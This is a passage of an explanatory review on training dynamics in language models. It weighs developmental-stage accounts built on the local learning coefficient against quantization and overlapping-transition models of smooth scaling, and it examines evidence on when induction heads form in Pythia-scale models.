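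Over the third and fourth stages, the regression model's LLC fell by 56 in total, while its squared error fell by only 0.12, compared with 2.21 in the second stage. Many weights went to zero in the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the output, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The researchers suspect that the zeroed weights explain part of the fall in the LLC. Standard measures of curvature, based on the second derivatives of the loss, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

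However, the Bayesian analogy does not easily explain falling LLCs. If a new region has a lower loss and a lower LLC, both terms of Watanabe's formula are lower there at every sample size, so the formula gives no critical point at which the posterior would switch to it. Hoogland and colleagues note that simplification at constant loss would also lower the free energy. They do not claim to know why the simplification happens when it does, and say that these stages still lack a full theoretical account.

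### Skills that wait for their components

Sceptics explain the same results without singular learning theory. They accept the order of events but regard the stages as only roughly discrete. They argue that many skills need several components and barely improve until all of them are partly in place. An attention head, for example, has to attend to the right position and pass on the right information. On this view, each such skill has its own S-shaped learning curve, and the apparent stages of the whole network are the times at which components become available.

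A small calculation shows how the waiting arises. Let a skill depend on the product of two parameters, u = a × b, with the loss ½(1 − u)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, and with a and b starting equal, the product follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

This is the equation of a logistic curve. If both parameters start at 0.01, u reaches 10 percent at time 3.5 and 90 percent at time 5.7. A skill that depended on a single parameter, with the loss ½(1 − a)² and the same starting value, would reach 10 percent at time 0.1 and 90 percent at time 2.3. The delay occurs because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and both are tiny at first. It involves no change in the data and no competition between simple and complex solutions.

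The small language model fits this account well. It cannot learn sequences of three or four tokens properly until it can tell positions apart, and its induction heads depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) shows an even clearer order in GPT-2-style transformers trained to complete artificial sentences, which were generated by a grammar with several nested levels of rules. The test loss on the last token fell in visible steps as the models first used statistics of three-token sequences and then learned the rules for larger and larger parts of the sentence. The levels were built into that data, whereas natural text involves many skills with no single order of prerequisites.

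Hoogland and colleagues can answer that the LLC located the boundaries without anyone specifying which components to look for. A researcher who tracked only skills would need to know beforehand that previous-token heads mattered. The falling LLCs are a better answer. The need to wait for components explains why an improvement comes late, but not why a network becomes simpler while its loss hardly changes, as happened in the regression model. This second argument is weaker for the language model, because its LLC fell only slightly and nobody has found the mechanism.

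The two accounts are compatible in a small model, since components that become available at about the same time could produce both the S-curves and the plateaus in the LLC. They differ on whether unrelated skills change together. The small model provides little evidence on this, because most of the changes that coincide belong to one sequence in which each depends on the one before. Counting spaces is the closest to an independent skill. It began soon after the first boundary, which favours the stage view, though it may itself depend on positional information. Measurements by Wang and colleagues show the heads' responses to several kinds of token changing rapidly throughout steps 900 to 9,000, with no obvious break at step 6,500.

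Hoogland and colleagues present their two models as case studies and do not claim that other transformers go through the same stages. The boundary at step 900, for example, may partly result from the learned table of positions, which most large models have replaced with a fixed rule. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough for plateaus to separate them. In larger models, they expect the changes to be more gradual but still separated by brief pauses.

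Those pauses are less certain to survive, because the LLC of the whole network pauses only when the contributions of all the skills being learned level off or cancel out at the same time. This can fail to happen even with two skills. *developmental stages in multi problem grokking* describes a small network that learned addition and multiplication together, in an experiment designed to find a separate stage for each. When one kind of problem was more common in the training data, the network mastered that kind sooner and the LLC began to fall earlier. But the LLC curve kept much the same shape at every ratio of the two, and it showed no boundary between learning to add and learning to multiply.

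## How many small transitions add up to a smooth curve

A large language model has to learn thousands of skills, unlike the small network that learned only addition and multiplication. The overlap view rests on the argument that transitions at different times can add up to a smooth fall in the loss, even when each one is abrupt.

### The quantization model

The best-known version of the argument comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss improves so predictably with size and training while particular abilities seem to arrive suddenly. They assume that networks learn in indivisible units, which they call quanta (singular: quantum). A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and the network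 learns the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that the frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

p(k) = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive constant, and dividing by ζ(1+α) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum only, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

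L(n) = a + (b − a) × Σ p(k), summed over all k > n

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(1+α))

The gap between the loss and its floor, a, therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of quanta the network has learned. If α is 0.5, the network has to learn four times as many quanta to halve the gap.

To model training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. The network then learns quantum k at a time proportional to k^(1+α), and the loss above the floor falls as t^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.5, the learning times grow as k^1.5, and halving this excess loss takes eight times as much training.

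"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" shows that many abrupt transitions can add up to a smooth curve in a real network, using a dataset built to fit the model's assumptions. The dataset had 500 tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even, and had to discover which three bits mattered. The task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss over all tasks declined smoothly.

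### Tentative evidence from Pythia

Natural text comes without a list of quanta, so Michaud and colleagues first measured how the average loss of the Pythia models depends on their size. For the six smallest models in their comparison, the loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, α is 0.083, and the frequencies of the quanta should fall off with an exponent of −1.083.

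To look for the quanta, the researchers selected 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (19 million parameters, excluding token embeddings) predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that these tokens probably rely on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense. For example, one contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers.

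The researchers repeated the grouping with different numbers of clusters and ranked the clusters by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the expected exponent but also with many others. They could also produce similar-looking curves by adding enough noise to an artificial version of the procedure. The result therefore supports the power law only weakly. Because it comes from a single small model rather than a series of checkpoints, it also doesn't show directly when the model learned anything.

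The loss on individual tokens fits the simple model less well. On a few tokens it dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues call the latter tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that several quanta contribute to each. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because enough small quanta can imitate any gradual improvement. They concede that treating the whole process as smooth may be simpler, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

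### When two transitions merge

The power law describes the total loss, but not whether the separate transitions remain visible in it. Suppose that progress on each skill follows a logistic curve in log time, like the score in the earlier example, with scale s. Its rate of change is a symmetrical hump centred on the curve's midpoint. Two skills with equal transitions produce two equal humps, and their sum has a valley halfway between them only if each hump curves upwards there. A logistic hump begins to curve upwards at a distance of s × ln(2 + √3), or about 1.317s, from its centre, so the midpoints must be more than about 2.63s apart in log time. If they are closer, the two transitions look like one broad transition.

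Now let s be 0.2, as in that example. Two equal skills then need a gap of 0.53 in log time, which means that the network must learn the second at least 1.69 times as late as the first. If the learning times grow as k^1.5, the gap between skill k and the next is 1.5 × ln(1 + 1/k), and only the first two gaps are wide enough:

| Skills | Ratio of learning times | Gap in log time | Gap needed, equal heights | Gap needed, heights proportional to frequency |
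|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 10 and 11 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Assuming equal heights makes transitions seem easier to distinguish than they are. In the quantization model, a skill lowers the average loss in proportion to its frequency, so later skills have lower humps. A low hump next to a high one can easily become just a shoulder. A transition one tenth as high as its neighbour needs a gap of about 5.6s to form a separate hump, or more than three times as many steps when s is 0.2. With heights proportional to frequency, the second gap in the table is also too narrow, and only the first two skills have their own humps.

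Comparing skills in pairs also makes them look more separate than they are, because the neighbours on either side help to fill each valley. If the sum includes all the later skills at equal height, the valley between the second and third skills disappears, though only just. The choice of exponent makes little difference. If learning times grow as k^1.083, as Pythia's loss would suggest, only the first gap passes the pairwise test.

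The transitions overlap more as training goes on. When the network in this example reaches the midpoint of its thousandth skill, about 590 skills are between 10 and 90 percent complete. To distinguish the thousandth skill's transition from the next, even if both had equal heights, s would have to be below 0.0006. A transition at step 100,000 would then take about 250 steps, a quarter of the interval between Pythia's checkpoints.

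However, this argument assumes that skills are independent and are learned in order of frequency. A skill that was learned late but lowered the loss on many tokens would stand out from the small transitions around it. So would a large group of skills that became learnable at once because they all depended on the same component. The quantization model excludes both cases by assumption, though Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependent quanta might be more realistic.

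### Models in which the transitions can be calculated

The blurring example takes the logistic curve and its width for granted. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived something close to it. In their model the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, which produces the same kind of delay as a skill that has to wait for its components. As a fraction of its final value, the strength of skill k at time t is

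R(k, t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) × exp(−c × p(k) × t))

where r is the fraction at the start and c depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. Because k enters only through p(k) × t, all skills with the same r trace the same curve, merely shifted in log time. The curve is logistic in ordinary time rather than log time, but the assumption of a common width holds exactly.

Nam and colleagues fitted the model to a small two-layer network learning a single parity task, then used it to predict when a network trained on five such tasks would learn each one. The predicted starting times were about right, but the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, the learning times also grew as k^(1+α).

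In their model, skills can come strictly one after another, each going from 5 to 95 percent before the next reaches 5 percent, but only if the starting strengths are small enough. As more skills are added, the required strength soon becomes extremely small. With α = 0.5 and a starting strength of one millionth, the first two skills each finish before the next begins, and the third narrowly fails to. For the hundredth skill to finish before the next began, the starting strength would have to be about 10^−171, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

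Theorists often study the limit in which the size of the starting parameters, ε, approaches zero. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) describes a model in which the waiting time for each feature grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. In this limit, the gaps between learning one feature and the next grow without bound, and the loss curve becomes a staircase. If the strengths of the features follow a power law, the loss does too.

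Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without first assuming that skills are independent. They studied a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network with many neurons, each of which represents a skill. Any neuron in the learning network could be drawn towards several of these targets at once, but they showed that the targets approximately separate during training and that the network learns each one in a short interval around a predictable time. When the weights of the targets follow a power law, the total error does too, until the size of the learning network limits it. The proof requires high-dimensional random Gaussian inputs and targets at right angles to one another, conditions very different from those of text.

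These results show that a curve can look smooth either because its transitions overlap or because they are separate but tiny. In the model of Nam and colleagues, the k-th skill removes about α/k of the remaining loss, so with α = 0.5 the hundredth skill removes only half a percent. With precise enough measurements, a researcher could count such separate transitions, but there would be thousands of them, so counting them would not reveal a few network-wide stages.

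### Abrupt changes under a smooth loss

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) demonstrate the mechanism most directly in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a small network on 64 parity tasks, each of which depended on two hidden bits. The most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each task collapsed quickly, but the transition in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median single-task transition. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs with other starting parameters or another assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency predicts the order well but imperfectly.

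Minniti and colleagues also allow quanta to depend on one another. In their theory, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and its difficulty depends on what the network already knows. In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private component with one that eight tasks shared. The loss on one of these tasks fell to about half a bit when the network learned the private component, around step 750. It stayed near that level for thousands of steps, then fell again when the network learned the shared component. The network would be unable to solve any of the eight tasks completely until it had learned that component. Shared components could therefore produce the synchrony that the stage view requires, if enough skills depended on the same one.

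The researchers have not tested the theory on natural language. Their closest test used a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words from 300 examples. From its checkpoints they extracted 13 candidate quanta, each of which either applied to a given prediction or did not. These accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer's contribution to learning. Thirteen components without the all-or-nothing restriction accounted for 75 to 79 percent. All-or-nothing units thus capture part of what this transformer learned, but considerably less accurately than unrestricted components do.

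For natural text, the closest evidence comes from Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They divide the loss in two ways. First they follow it on each token separately. Then they split each token's change in loss between two checkpoints into parts due to movement of the parameters in particular directions:

change in loss on x ≈ Σ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b), summed over directions b

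The method adds a correction for curvature and uses directions in which the average loss curves most strongly at some point in training. Dividing the loss by direction matters because a token may depend on several skills, which could improve through movement in different directions. For each direction, a clustering program then groups tokens whose share of the loss changed similarly over time.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters as it learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position in the answer, but not by whether they involved carrying a one. At most 51 percent of the tokens in any of these clusters involved a carry, compared with up to 97 percent with the new method. The average loss was nearly flat after step 1,000, yet 35.5 percent of the new clusters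 had what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough after that point. None of the clusters based on the ordinary loss did.

The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that the researchers kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The loss of such clusters along single directions changed suddenly at various times in training. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

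This is good evidence that a smooth loss can hide differences in timing, but weaker evidence that the hidden changes are abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's improvement accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a moment. The 35.5 percent figure is therefore the share of clusters whose greatest acceleration comes late on average, regardless of how sharp it is. The researchers also discard directions along which the average loss rises, and then, for each remaining direction, the tokens whose loss rises along it. On average this removes nearly half the tokens in the addition experiment and more than half in the Wikipedia one. This is sensible in a search for learning, but the remaining clusters do not represent everything that happened in the network. The method would be difficult to apply to models with more than a billion parameters,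 because the directions take a lot of computation to find and the procedure needs closely spaced checkpoints.

### A smooth loss without sudden skills

The argument so far runs from abrupt skills to a smooth loss. The reverse inference fails, as Nam and colleagues' own work makes clear. They replaced the product of two parameters with a single parameter, so that each skill began to improve at once, with no plateau. Its strength, again as a fraction of the final value, is then

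R(k, t) = 1 − exp(−c × p(k) × t)

A skill of this kind needs about 22 times as many steps to reach 90 percent as to reach 10 percent, compared with 2.4 times in the blurring example. Yet the total loss follows the same power law.

The reason is that only the product of frequency and time matters. Let f(p × t) be the fraction of its loss that a skill of frequency p still has at time t. The total is the sum of p(k) × f(p(k) × t) over all skills. Replacing the sum with an integral and k with the variable z = p(k) × t gives

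L(t) ∝ t^(−α/(1+α)) × ∫ f(z) × z^(−1/(1+α)) dz

The shape of a skill's learning curve affects only the integral, which is a constant. So whether skills are learned abruptly or gradually changes the height of the loss curve but not its exponent.

Other theories explain the smooth curve without starting from skills. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a power law from modes, independent mathematical components of the function to be learned, whose contributions to the loss fall off regularly. The network fits the largest contributions first, and a mode need not correspond to an ability that a person would recognise. An older explanation by Sharma and Kaplan, which Michaud and colleagues cite as a rival, uses approximation theory to relate the power law's exponent to the dimension of the data. According to *Neural Quadratic Forms*, by contrast, abrupt learning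 of single features can add up to any decreasing loss curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence for that theory.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that language models learn tasks gradually during training, even tasks on which performance seems to jump from one model size to the next. This gradual improvement could still come from discrete skills, because a task may draw on many quanta that the model learns at different times.

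A smooth loss is also compatible with the stage view, since two of the stage boundaries in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model hardly showed in its loss. The blurring calculation shows why thousands of evenly spread transitions would not be visible in an average, but it assumes the even spread. In a real model, skills might instead appear in clusters because they depend on a few shared components. Researchers can find out only by measuring separately when many skills appear, or by looking for a component that many of them depend on.

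## Whether the formation of induction heads persists in large models

The induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that lets a transformer copy patterns from earlier in the same text, is the best-known candidate for a component on which many skills depend. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it as a case study in the chapters on features, circuits and learning dynamics in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The circuit forms early and quickly in training, and researchers have seen it form in models ranging from two-layer transformers to those with 13 billion parameters. Its formation is probably the best single piece of evidence for discrete developmental stages in large models, unless it is only the arrival of one unusually useful skill.

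### How two heads copy a pattern

Take the text "Mrs Okafor opened the door. Mrs" and suppose that every word is one token. Word-pair statistics from training are of little use here, because a great many surnames can follow "Mrs". The circuit gets to "Okafor" in three steps:

1. At the position of "Okafor", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token before it. The head adds a record to the residual stream at that position: the preceding token was "Mrs".
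2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The record at "Okafor" matches, so the head attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies the token it has found into the residual stream at the current position, which makes "Okafor" more probable as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because of how a head determines its attention weights. The head computes a query vector q from the current position i and a key vector k from each earlier position j, and the attention weight grows with q(i) · k(j). In the first layer, the key at "Okafor" contains information about "Okafor" but not about the word before it. The record from the previous-token head supplies the information about that preceding word.

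To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers feed it a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row and compute a prefix-matching score for every head:

score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over the n positions i of the second copy

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and i − n + 1 is the position just after the token's first occurrence. A head that always attended to that position would score 1. Because the tokens are random, memorised phrases cannot produce a high score.

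In large models, some heads that pass this test do more than literal copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a head in a 40-layer model with a score of 0.85. When a text gives the same content in English, French and German, this head attends to the matching words of a translation. Another head, with a score of 0.94, puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines built from the same template as the current one. These examples are hand-picked, but they make it plausible that the circuit supports a wider range of skills than its definition suggests.

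### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Like Hoogland and colleagues, they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens. The difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. This means the typical probability of the correct token was at most 16 percent higher at position 500 than at position 50 before the rise, and about 50 percent higher after it.

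Induction heads appeared in the same window of training as the gain in in-context learning. The aggregate loss also had a visible bump there, the only place where the curve did not flatten steadily. A one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning. The gain was nearly the same size in all the deeper models. Large models predicted better than small ones at every point in a text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the measure of in-context learning compares only later tokens.

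To test whether the circuit caused the change, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

k′(j) = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Okafor" then contains information about "Mrs" without help from another head. One-layer models with this alteration did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time in their small models. In those without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning turned out to depend on induction heads.

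The evidence for large models was weaker. Only two of the 34 models had more than a billion parameters (2.7 billion and 13 billion). The researchers presented the altered architecture only for models with one and two layers, and they did not disable heads in the large models because the computation needed to do so for every head grows faster than model size. They also trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset received the same text in the same order, so a peculiarity of the text at around 2.5 billion tokens could in principle have affected all the large models at once. This is less likely because the small models changed in the same way when trained on a different dataset, which consisted of books.

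It was also unclear how sharp the change was in large models. Those models had checkpoints at each doubling of the step count, with one after 2.15 billion tokens and the next after at least 4.3 billion, so most of the change falls between neighbouring checkpoints. The curves show that the change took no more than a doubling or two of training time, but not whether it was much faster.

### When the heads form

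Induction heads do not always form after the same number of training tokens. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found that their two-layer models, trained with only four sequences in each batch, formed induction heads after about 64 million tokens, while three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, formed them after about 2 billion. The timing evidently depends on the number of parameter updates as well as the amount of text.

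Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turned this into a formula and extended the evidence to Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each of 35 models they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head, plotted it over training, and fitted three connected straight lines. The first bend marks the start of the rise. The number of updates before that point is roughly

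U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Multiplying by B × C converts updates into tokens:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With a batch four times as large, the heads thus begin to form after about 40 percent fewer updates but 2.4 times as many tokens. For Pythia, whose batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives a start at around step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens, between the checkpoints for steps 256 and 512. This is earlier than Olsson and colleagues' window partly because it marks only the beginning of the rise.

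The exponents have standard errors of 0.04 for batch size and 0.07 for sequence length. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts include batch size and sequence length, so they would correlate even if the formula predicted the number of updates badly. The starting point varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of between 2 and 16 percent in six configurations repeated with three random seeds.

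Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads began to form. Adding it to the formula gave an exponent of −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model a hundred times larger could therefore begin to form them anywhere from 45 percent earlier to nearly 80 percent later. This rules out a large delay over the range tested, but not a moderate one. The three largest models share a single batch size and sequence length, so they test the effect of size at only one setting and add little evidence about the other exponents.

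Extrapolating to the much larger batches of current training runs is risky for another reason. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences should have cut the number of updates by 40 percent. In the repeated runs, the number fell by only about 16 percent, from roughly 970 to 810. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond some batch size the number of updates stops falling, because a larger batch no longer improves the gradient much. The token count would then grow in proportion to the batch size.

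Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred within a sequence and how often the same token followed it as before. If the following token was the same only 10 percent of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. When a tenth of all tokens were recurrences, the heads formed if the following token matched at least 30 percent of the time. Long sequences of natural text contain plenty of such repetition, and large models train on the same text as small ones, so it would be surprising if the circuit disappeared with size. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported finding likely induction heads in the fully trained GPT2-XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

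### Training a model not to copy

Finding induction heads in large models does not show how much else depends on them. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this at 1 and 2.8 billion parameters by training pairs of models in Pythia's configuration. One model in each pair was trained normally. The other was trained with a loss that left out any token completing a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. If "Mrs Okafor" had appeared before, predicting the second "Okafor" did not reduce the model's loss. This removed 31.7 percent of the training tokens from the 1-billion-parameter model's loss.

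Masking suppressed induction heads, though not completely. At step 5,000, the normal 1-billion-parameter model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for the masked model. A control model that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5 percent, so a general loss of training signal does not explain the masked model's low score. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, after a sudden rise. Only one head in the masked model reached that level, and it took 1,800 steps to do so.

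Şahin and colleagues then gave both models tasks with five worked examples in the prompt. In some of the tasks the answer has to come from the prompt, as when the model must pick the first of five listed words. In the 34 tasks that they call abstractive, the model has to produce something new, such as the capital of a country after seeing other countries with their capitals. Some of these have so few possible answers that the right one often occurs among the examples, so the researchers also ran a version that excluded such prompts. Accuracy at the end of training, in percent, was as follows:

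| Task | 1 billion, normal | 1 billion, masked | 2.8 billion, normal | 2.8 billion, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 42.0 |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 | 58.3 | 12.1 |
| 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| The same, answer not among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

The masked models lost much of their ability to retrieve information from the prompt. They did about as well as the normal models on abstractive tasks, and better when copying an answer could not help. Part of that advantage comes from the normal models' tendency to copy wrong answers from the examples. Absolute accuracy was low, as expected for models trained on 42 and 52 billion tokens, and the result may not extend to abilities that only stronger models have.

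A stricter version of the experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model, also left out tokens that only resembled a repetition, which removed 52.5 percent of the training tokens. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 percent when the answer was not among the examples. Şahin and colleagues note that this version probably discards useful training signal unrelated to copying. Even so, the model named the right capital 29 percent of the time, about as often as the normal model.

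The masking limits what the experiment can prove. The loss excludes every token that continues an earlier pair, so the earlier continuation would be wrong for the tokens that remain. Training therefore rewards the model for finding a repetition and predicting a different continuation. The masked model seems to have learned this: six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the repeated token less likely, compared with two of ten in the normal model. So the circuit's first step, finding the match, partly survived. The experiment shows that abstractive tasks need neither strong copying nor the sudden formation of many induction heads, but they could still depend on parts of the same circuit.

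Previous-token heads are plausibly part of that mechanism. Disabling the two strongest ones brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the masked models lost less accuracy. In normal training, many skills may therefore come to rely on a few heads that are also part of the induction circuit, although the masked models show that this degree of reliance is not inevitable.

### Heads that represent the task

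Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function vector heads, which produce a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the capital". When later layers use this representation, the model performs the task. According to Şahin and colleagues' account, they found that these heads have a larger causal effect than induction heads on how well a model performs tasks from examples. They also found that, in a fully trained model, the difference in loss between early and late tokens depends strongly on induction heads but is a poor predictor of performance on such tasks.

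This weakens the conclusion that Olsson and colleagues hoped to draw. Their measure jumps when induction heads form, so it seemed that in-context learning in general develops at that point. If the measure mostly reflects copying, the jump shows only that the model has learned to copy. The masked models support this reading. They also developed function vector heads, and disabling these hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than disabling the heads with high prefix-matching scores.

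By contrast, Yin and Steinhardt observed that some heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later became function vector heads, which also matter for in-context learning. Prefix matching peaked and then declined in many heads of Şahin and colleagues' normal model, which fits this pattern. Induction heads could therefore be a precursor to function vector heads. However, the evidence is correlational, and the masked models formed function vector heads with very little development of induction heads.

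### A stage boundary or one conspicuous transition

The formation of induction heads meets two of the conditions for a stage fairly well. It recurs with different random seeds, at least up to a billion parameters, and it is clear what changes. The change also seems sharp, because Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, far more often than Pythia's developers did at that point in training, and still saw a sudden rise in their 1-billion-parameter model.

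Whether other changes happen at the same time is harder to establish. Olsson and colleagues list several in the window when induction heads form. When they summarised each model's predictions in two dimensions, the path the model followed during training changed direction in that window. Before the window, the loss of large models fell faster with the logarithm of training time than that of small models, and afterwards it fell more slowly. Aoyama and Wilcox add that the models' predictions matched human reading times best at about the same time, in three of the four reading datasets they used.

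But all these measures depend on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and copying affects many of them. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the context. A model can predict many of these tokens in other ways, so that share is an upper estimate of how often exact copying helps. By comparison, in the quantization model with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived from Pythia, the most useful quantum would help with about 8 percent of tokens, and every other quantum with fewer. A sudden improvement in copying would change almost any average over tokens, even if nothing else in the network changed at that moment. The bump in the loss is therefore compatible with the overlap view, which allows for an occasional large transition.

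A better test leaves out the tokens that copying can predict. Şahin and colleagues recomputed the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens using only texts in which neither token completed an earlier pair. In the normal 1-billion-parameter model, this version of the measure improved gradually, with no jump. A network-wide reorganisation should have left some trace in this measure.

The timing of improvement on abstractive tasks, where the answer is not among the examples, supports the same conclusion. In two further runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the usual measure of in-context learning peaked at step 1,600, after 3.4 billion tokens. Accuracy on abstractive tasks stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose in both the normal and the masked models. The scoring rule may explain some of the delay, because it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. It does not explain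 why the masked models, which had no sudden transition, began to improve at the same time as the normal ones.

Attention to grammar may also develop at a different time. Aoyama and Wilcox measured how closely the attention of the best heads follows grammatical links between words, such as that between a verb and its object. In the small Pythia models, this measure began rising sharply at about 0.5 billion tokens, while in-context learning improved most between 1 and 2 billion. The token count doubles only once or twice between the two changes, which is few compared with the doublings in a whole training run, so supporters of the stage view could treat both changes as one long event. The boundary between stages would then last about as long as the induction circuit takes to form.

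In models above a billion parameters, the formation of induction heads looks more like one early transition with a very wide effect on the loss than like the boundary of a network-wide stage. Large models have many more heads, though, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that other circuits combining heads from different layers might form in the same period of training, which could change this conclusion. Measures of copying would miss these circuits, and the loss on tokens that copying cannot predict would reveal them only if the circuits improved prediction immediately.

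### The share of a modern training run

In Pythia's configuration, the transition lasts from about step 400, the start given by the formula, to about step 1,600, when in-context learning peaked in the runs by Şahin and colleagues. This interval covers 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.8 percent of Pythia's training.

The transition takes up a much smaller share of a current run. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. If each batch in a run of that length holds 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives a start at around step 100. If the transition again ends at four times its starting step, it takes up 10 billion tokens, or 0.07 percent of the run. If larger batches no longer reduce the number of updates it needs, it still lasts from step 400 to step 1,600 and takes up 40 billion tokens, or 0.27 percent. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, the share is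 about a tenth in both cases, as it is in Pythia, so the transition is brief relative to the whole run but not to the early part of training.

Frontier models very probably go through the same transition, since they also learn from text full of repetition, but this is an extrapolation. Even among open models, almost all the evidence above a billion parameters comes from Pythia and models trained in its configuration. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first OLMo models have no public checkpoints early enough to show the transition, and the same is probably true of K2-Horizon. In a run as long as K2-Horizon's, more than 99 percent of training would come after the transition, and any stage boundary there would need a different cause.

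## Phases reported across whole models above a billion parameters

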